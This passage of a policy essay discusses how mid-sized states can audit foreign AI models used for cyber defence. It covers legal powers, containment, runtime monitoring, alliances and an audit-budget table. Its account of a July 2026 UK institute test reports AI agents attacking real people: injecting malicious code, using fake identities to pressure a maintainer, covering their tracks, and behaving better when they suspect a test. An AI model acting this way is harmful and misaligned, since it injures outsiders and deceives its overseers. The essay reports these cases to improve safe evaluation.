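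Even with this law, Europe sometimes has to negotiate, as it did to get Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It also needs people who can use its legal powers, and the AI Office divides its staff among safety, regulation, research policy and help for European companies. It would make sense for the Commission to appoint testers from national institutes, who are able to examine the models it has the right to demand.

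A state with the right to see a model's weights still needs somewhere safe to examine them. Merchant says developers can physically transfer closed weights into classified government systems, so some countries already have the necessary rooms and machines. But permission to run a model doesn't by itself allow a state to inspect the model's internals, and each new version needs another transfer. The state could instead send inspectors to the developer. That is safer for the developer's secrets, but METR and Redwood's visits to OpenAI showed how much control the host then has over what inspectors see.

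Investigating an incident requires different powers, including the right to order companies to preserve records, to interview their staff, and to examine a model that never went on sale. None of the institutions in the table clearly has all these powers for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A state could give them to its existing cybersecurity agency or accident investigators, with the AI institute providing the technical staff. This would keep the institute's routine testing separate from investigations that might lead to lawsuits, which should make developers less nervous about talking to the institute.

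### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

An auditor that tests models for hacking ability can itself cause an attack. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new test network with an existing one in 122 attempts by seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full hacking ability.

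AISI later found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 attempts. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 attempts, and the other five models took none. These aren't reliable rates for each model, because the attempts weren't independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

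In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to make them or their AI coding tools run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

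AISI detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because an agent was using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, since nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. Staff then stopped all the attempts within an hour.

Some of the causes were mistakes in the test. AISI had set up several attempts incorrectly, so the agent believed it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But other agents did the same things with correct instructions. Willison (2026) criticised the lack of network restrictions. AISI already restricted network access closely in all its other tests, and acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open access as models improved.

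In October, AISI reported that it had replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said that such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. An auditor therefore can't rely on a model's answers to predict what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. If the models behave better when they suspect a test, part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

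AISI was not unusually careless, since Anthropic also found four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. To look for other incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic scan had flagged, and found none as serious. AISI rechecked about 40,000 of its past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Both searches came after the tests, too late to prevent any harm.

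A new institute should build containment before it tests anything. It can copy the software an agent will need onto a machine with no route to the internet. A package store that forwards download requests is riskier, because OpenAI's agents got out through one. If a test needs internet access, the institute can allow only a short list of addresses and use a monitor to stop the agent if it tries any other.

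Someone also has to be available when the alarm sounds. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, a sixth of a 30-person institute. A small institute could instead run its riskiest tests only during office hours and have the machines shut down automatically in the evening. Long tests would be slower, but this would cost much less than staffing the night shift, and it would make developers more willing to hand over a dangerous model. After AISI's incident, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

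### Checking agents while they run

Even a well-contained test happens before the model meets real users, files and attackers. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue in their paper for Carnegie Europe that European rules depend too much on checks at this stage. Ordinary software behaves the same way each time, so an inspector can approve a version once. An AI agent's behaviour varies with its surroundings and tools, and can change when it reads a malicious file, so an agent that passes a security assessment today may behave less safely next month in another organisation.

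They want organisations to monitor the agents they use, limit what those agents may do and log their actions. Organisations would report failures through shared channels, which ENISA would coordinate with national incident-response teams. They also call for a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. For critical sectors, they propose minimum security requirements that apply while agents run, and rules for buying agents. They also want governments to watch the services that hostile agents need, such as access to models, cloud computing and payments, and to have clear legal authority to cut attackers off.

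This approach has an advantage that Csernatoni and Pawlak don't emphasise. A state needs a foreign developer's cooperation to inspect the developer's training records, but it can order a hospital on its own territory to log what an AI defender did, whoever made the model and whether or not its weights are public.

Sampling can also keep the work manageable. Suppose 40 hospitals each have an AI defender that takes 16 containment actions a day, the rate in Canale's simulation. Reviewing all 640 actions at five minutes each would take 53 hours a day. Reviewing a random tenth would take a little over five hours, less than one person's working day. If even 2% of the actions targeted harmless machines, the reviewer would see about nine such mistakes a week and could tell whether they were becoming more common.

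Supporters of certification can fairly reply that a state has the most influence before anyone buys the product. Once hospitals depend on an agent at night, a regulator may hesitate to suspend it because that could leave them without protection. Monitoring detects a hidden trigger only after somebody has used it, if at all. Random samples, like random tests, can miss a rare fault until an attacker exploits it.

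Another objection is that much of the work would fall to hospitals and small utilities, which Csernatoni and Pawlak themselves consider the most vulnerable. They have the fewest people to keep logs and answer a regulator's questions. The logs also need protection, because they can contain passwords. In one test of AI defenders, an attacker found a new administrator password in a monitoring system's records. Collecting such records from 40 hospitals in one place would create a very attractive target. It would be safer to leave the logs with the hospitals and send the reviewer only the selected cases, with passwords removed.

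Csernatoni and Pawlak also make the current law sound more fixed than it is. The AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems to monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. But the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, which keeps many defensive AI systems out of the high-risk category. The gap they describe therefore exists for this use, and the EU could narrow it by extending these duties to AI systems that can isolate machines or revoke credentials.

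Certification and continued oversight work best together. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that certification is useful but think that oversight shouldn't end there. A reasonable rule would require testing an agent before it receives authority to act, logging continuously afterwards, and testing again whenever the agent gets a new model or a more powerful tool.

### Which models to rely on

How much a state can check depends partly on where its models come from. The most ambitious option is to build a national model that rivals the best, which would cost around US$500 billion according to an estimate cited by Merchant. Britain's planned £1.6 billion for sovereign AI (£500 million for domestic companies and £1.1 billion for hardware) is less than half of one per cent of that. Merchant argues that A$5 billion would buy Australia a model too weak to replace the leading ones, and that France's Mistral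 and Canada's Cohere are falling further behind despite heavy investment.

The $500 billion figure is probably too high for a state that only wants a good defensive model. Moonshot has matched a tightly controlled American model on AISI's test networks, presumably for far less money. Even with a national model, the state would need to audit foreign models, because attackers and many local companies would still use them. A smaller national effort might be worth paying for because it would train people to understand how developers build models and what they might hide.

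Merchant's alternative is managed dependence. Australia would accept that it needs American AI and try to reduce the risk of losing access. It would seek the same models as Americans, at the same time as they get them, and enough computing capacity in Australia to run them for sensitive work. It would negotiate separately with the US government, the developers and the cloud companies. In return, it would offer processed minerals, sites for data centres that train American models, and evaluations informed by its intelligence on China.

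On this argument, the United States would damage its own supply chain if it cut Australia off. Merchant rejects threats to withhold these assets, because Australia's value as a partner depends on trust. She thinks neodymium-praseodymium, which goes into magnets, is currently the only critical mineral for which Australia's projected share of supply from outside China is large enough to give it this influence. Gallium could become another if Australia built a second refinery. Countries with no such minerals and little spare electricity would have much less to offer.

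Britain's experience is discouraging for this strategy. It had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, close intelligence ties with Washington and the best-funded institute, but the White House still asked developers to hold models back. Merchant, who published her report a month earlier, in August, had already warned that the United States had tied its technology agreement with Britain to unrelated trade talks, which allowed Washington to suspend it. She could reply that access returned quickly, perhaps because the relationship was valuable. Managed dependence may therefore shorten interruptions without preventing them.

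An agreement that guarantees a state access to a model doesn't necessarily give it the right to audit the model, so the state should ask for both. At a minimum, it should be able to test each version before its hospitals receive it, get advance notice of changes, and obtain records quickly after an attack. Developers might accept these terms from a large customer even where no law requires them to.

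Sharing the work with allies is cheaper than auditing alone. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain planned to cooperate with France, Germany and Canada. Merchant suggests that Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, jointly test major open-weight models and combine the results with what their agencies know about attackers. Allies could share test networks and avoid duplicating work on the same Chinese model.

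But pooling does not make a group more independent than its members. Britain provides 88% of the A$150.5 million that Britain, Canada and Australia together spend on their institutes each year. When they pool their work, Canada and Australia mostly rely on Britain's AISI, which relies on American consent for access to closed models. If Washington withheld a model from Britain, the whole group would lose its main source of results. Each member should therefore keep enough staff to repeat a few important tests, partly so that it can judge whether to trust the others' work.

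A state can audit open-weight models without the developer's consent. It can download the files, examine them for as long as it likes and publish what it finds. It can also require hospitals to use the exact version it tested. These models are the best place to start for a new institute with few staff and no legal powers. Merchant objects that they lag behind the leading models and that developers may stop publishing them. Both objections matter more to a state choosing its only supplier than to one choosing what to audit, since a model that hospitals already use needs checking even if it lags behind.

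Most mid-sized states will probably combine these options. They can run audited open-weight models where losing access would be most dangerous, buy access to hosted models for difficult work, and share the cost of testing both with allies. Building a national frontier model is the least useful way to spend the first few million.

### What a mid-sized state might audit first

Suppose a country of ten million people gives its new institute £6 million a year. After paying its core staff and buying machines, the institute has £1.5 million left for audits. The four candidates are an open-weight model that isolates machines in public hospitals, a hosted model that protects the electricity grid, a tool that sorts alerts for ministries, and a powerful American model that nobody in the country can buy yet but that attackers might steal or misuse.

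The institute can estimate the value of each audit by multiplying together the yearly loss it expects from the model's faults, the chance that the audit finds those faults, and the chance that the state can then get them fixed.

| What to audit | Expected yearly loss | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of getting it fixed | Loss avoided | Cost of audit | Loss avoided per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
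| Hospitals' containment agent | £5 million | 50% | 90% | £2.25 million | £0.6 million | £3.75 |
| Grid's hosted model | £10 million | 30% | 60% | £1.8 million | £0.9 million | £2.00 |
| Ministries' alert sorter | £1 million | 50% | 90% | £0.45 million | £0.3 million | £1.50 |
| Unreleased American model | £25 million | 20% | 5% | £0.25 million | £1 million | £0.25 |

The institute should spend its £1.5 million on the hospitals and the grid. The American model poses the largest risk, but auditing it ranks last because the state can do so little about any faults it finds. Even if better testers doubled the chance of finding a fault to 40%, the audit would avoid only 50 pence of losses per pound spent. If a new law or treaty raised the chance of getting the fault fixed from 5% to 50%, the audit would avoid £2.50 of losses per pound and rank second. If five allies instead shared the cost equally,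 and each stood to avoid the same £0.25 million of losses, the audit would avoid £1.25 per pound for each of them.

The institute's estimates of loss will be rough, but it can estimate the chance of a fix better by asking who would have to agree to it. The health ministry can itself order a change to the hospitals' agent. The grid operator can threaten to buy its model from someone else, but the developer may not care much about losing one customer in a country of ten million.

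The hospital audit should begin with a list of what the agent is allowed to do. The institute would then build a copy of a hospital network, cut it off from the internet and attack it. Some attacks would include hidden instructions in the local language. The testers would count how often the agent missed an intruder, obeyed an intruder or disabled something doctors needed. They should also include days with no attack, to measure how much disruption false alarms would cause.

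If the agent passed, the institute would record a fingerprint of its files and let hospitals use that version for the tested actions. A reviewer would then check a sample of the agent's actions every day. If the agent failed, the ministry could limit it to sorting alerts while the supplier fixed the problem, so hospitals would still get some benefit.

### Sovereignty with foreign chips and models

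A country that tests models on foreign chips remains partly dependent. Merchant argues that building Australian data centres would only shift Australia's reliance from an American cloud company to an American chip supplier. Renting from an American cloud company in Australia is no safer legally, because the US government can direct the company to restrict machines outside the United States. Australia's main AI platform for government agencies runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon will operate Australia's new Top Secret cloud.

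Reliance on foreign graphics cards is a serious problem for a country that wants to run all its AI at home, but a smaller one for an auditor. An audit institute may need dozens of cards, while a national service would need many thousands. Cards the institute already owns will generally keep working if the supplier's government bans further exports, and most audits can wait a few weeks for a machine. The institute would fall behind gradually as models grew, which would give it time to find other suppliers or share machines with an ally.

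Dependence on the audited companies for money is more worrying. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory. The companies know the risks well and the laboratory may do valuable work, but a government that expects such help might hesitate to publish a harsh report on either company. An audit institute should pay for the models it tests and for those it uses to analyse the results, even when a developer offers them for free.

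A state can audit foreign AI models without building its own, just as it can inspect imported food without growing any. If a developer refuses an inspection, the state can stop its hospitals from buying that developer's AI defender. But this threat only works if the developer wants the market. The EU is large enough for a developer to care, while a country of ten million might hurt its own hospitals more than the company. Blocking sales also doesn't stop an attacker who uses the model from abroad.

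A state can audit open-weight models, and the conduct of agents on its own territory, almost independently. For hosted models that companies sell there, it can obtain a good deal of evidence through law and purchasing power, though the developer will still control some of it. Access to unreleased foreign models depends on goodwill, which even a well-funded institute can lose at short notice. An audit should state which findings the institute tested itself and which it accepted from the developer, so that a defender such as a hospital can tell how much of its protection depends on the developer's word.
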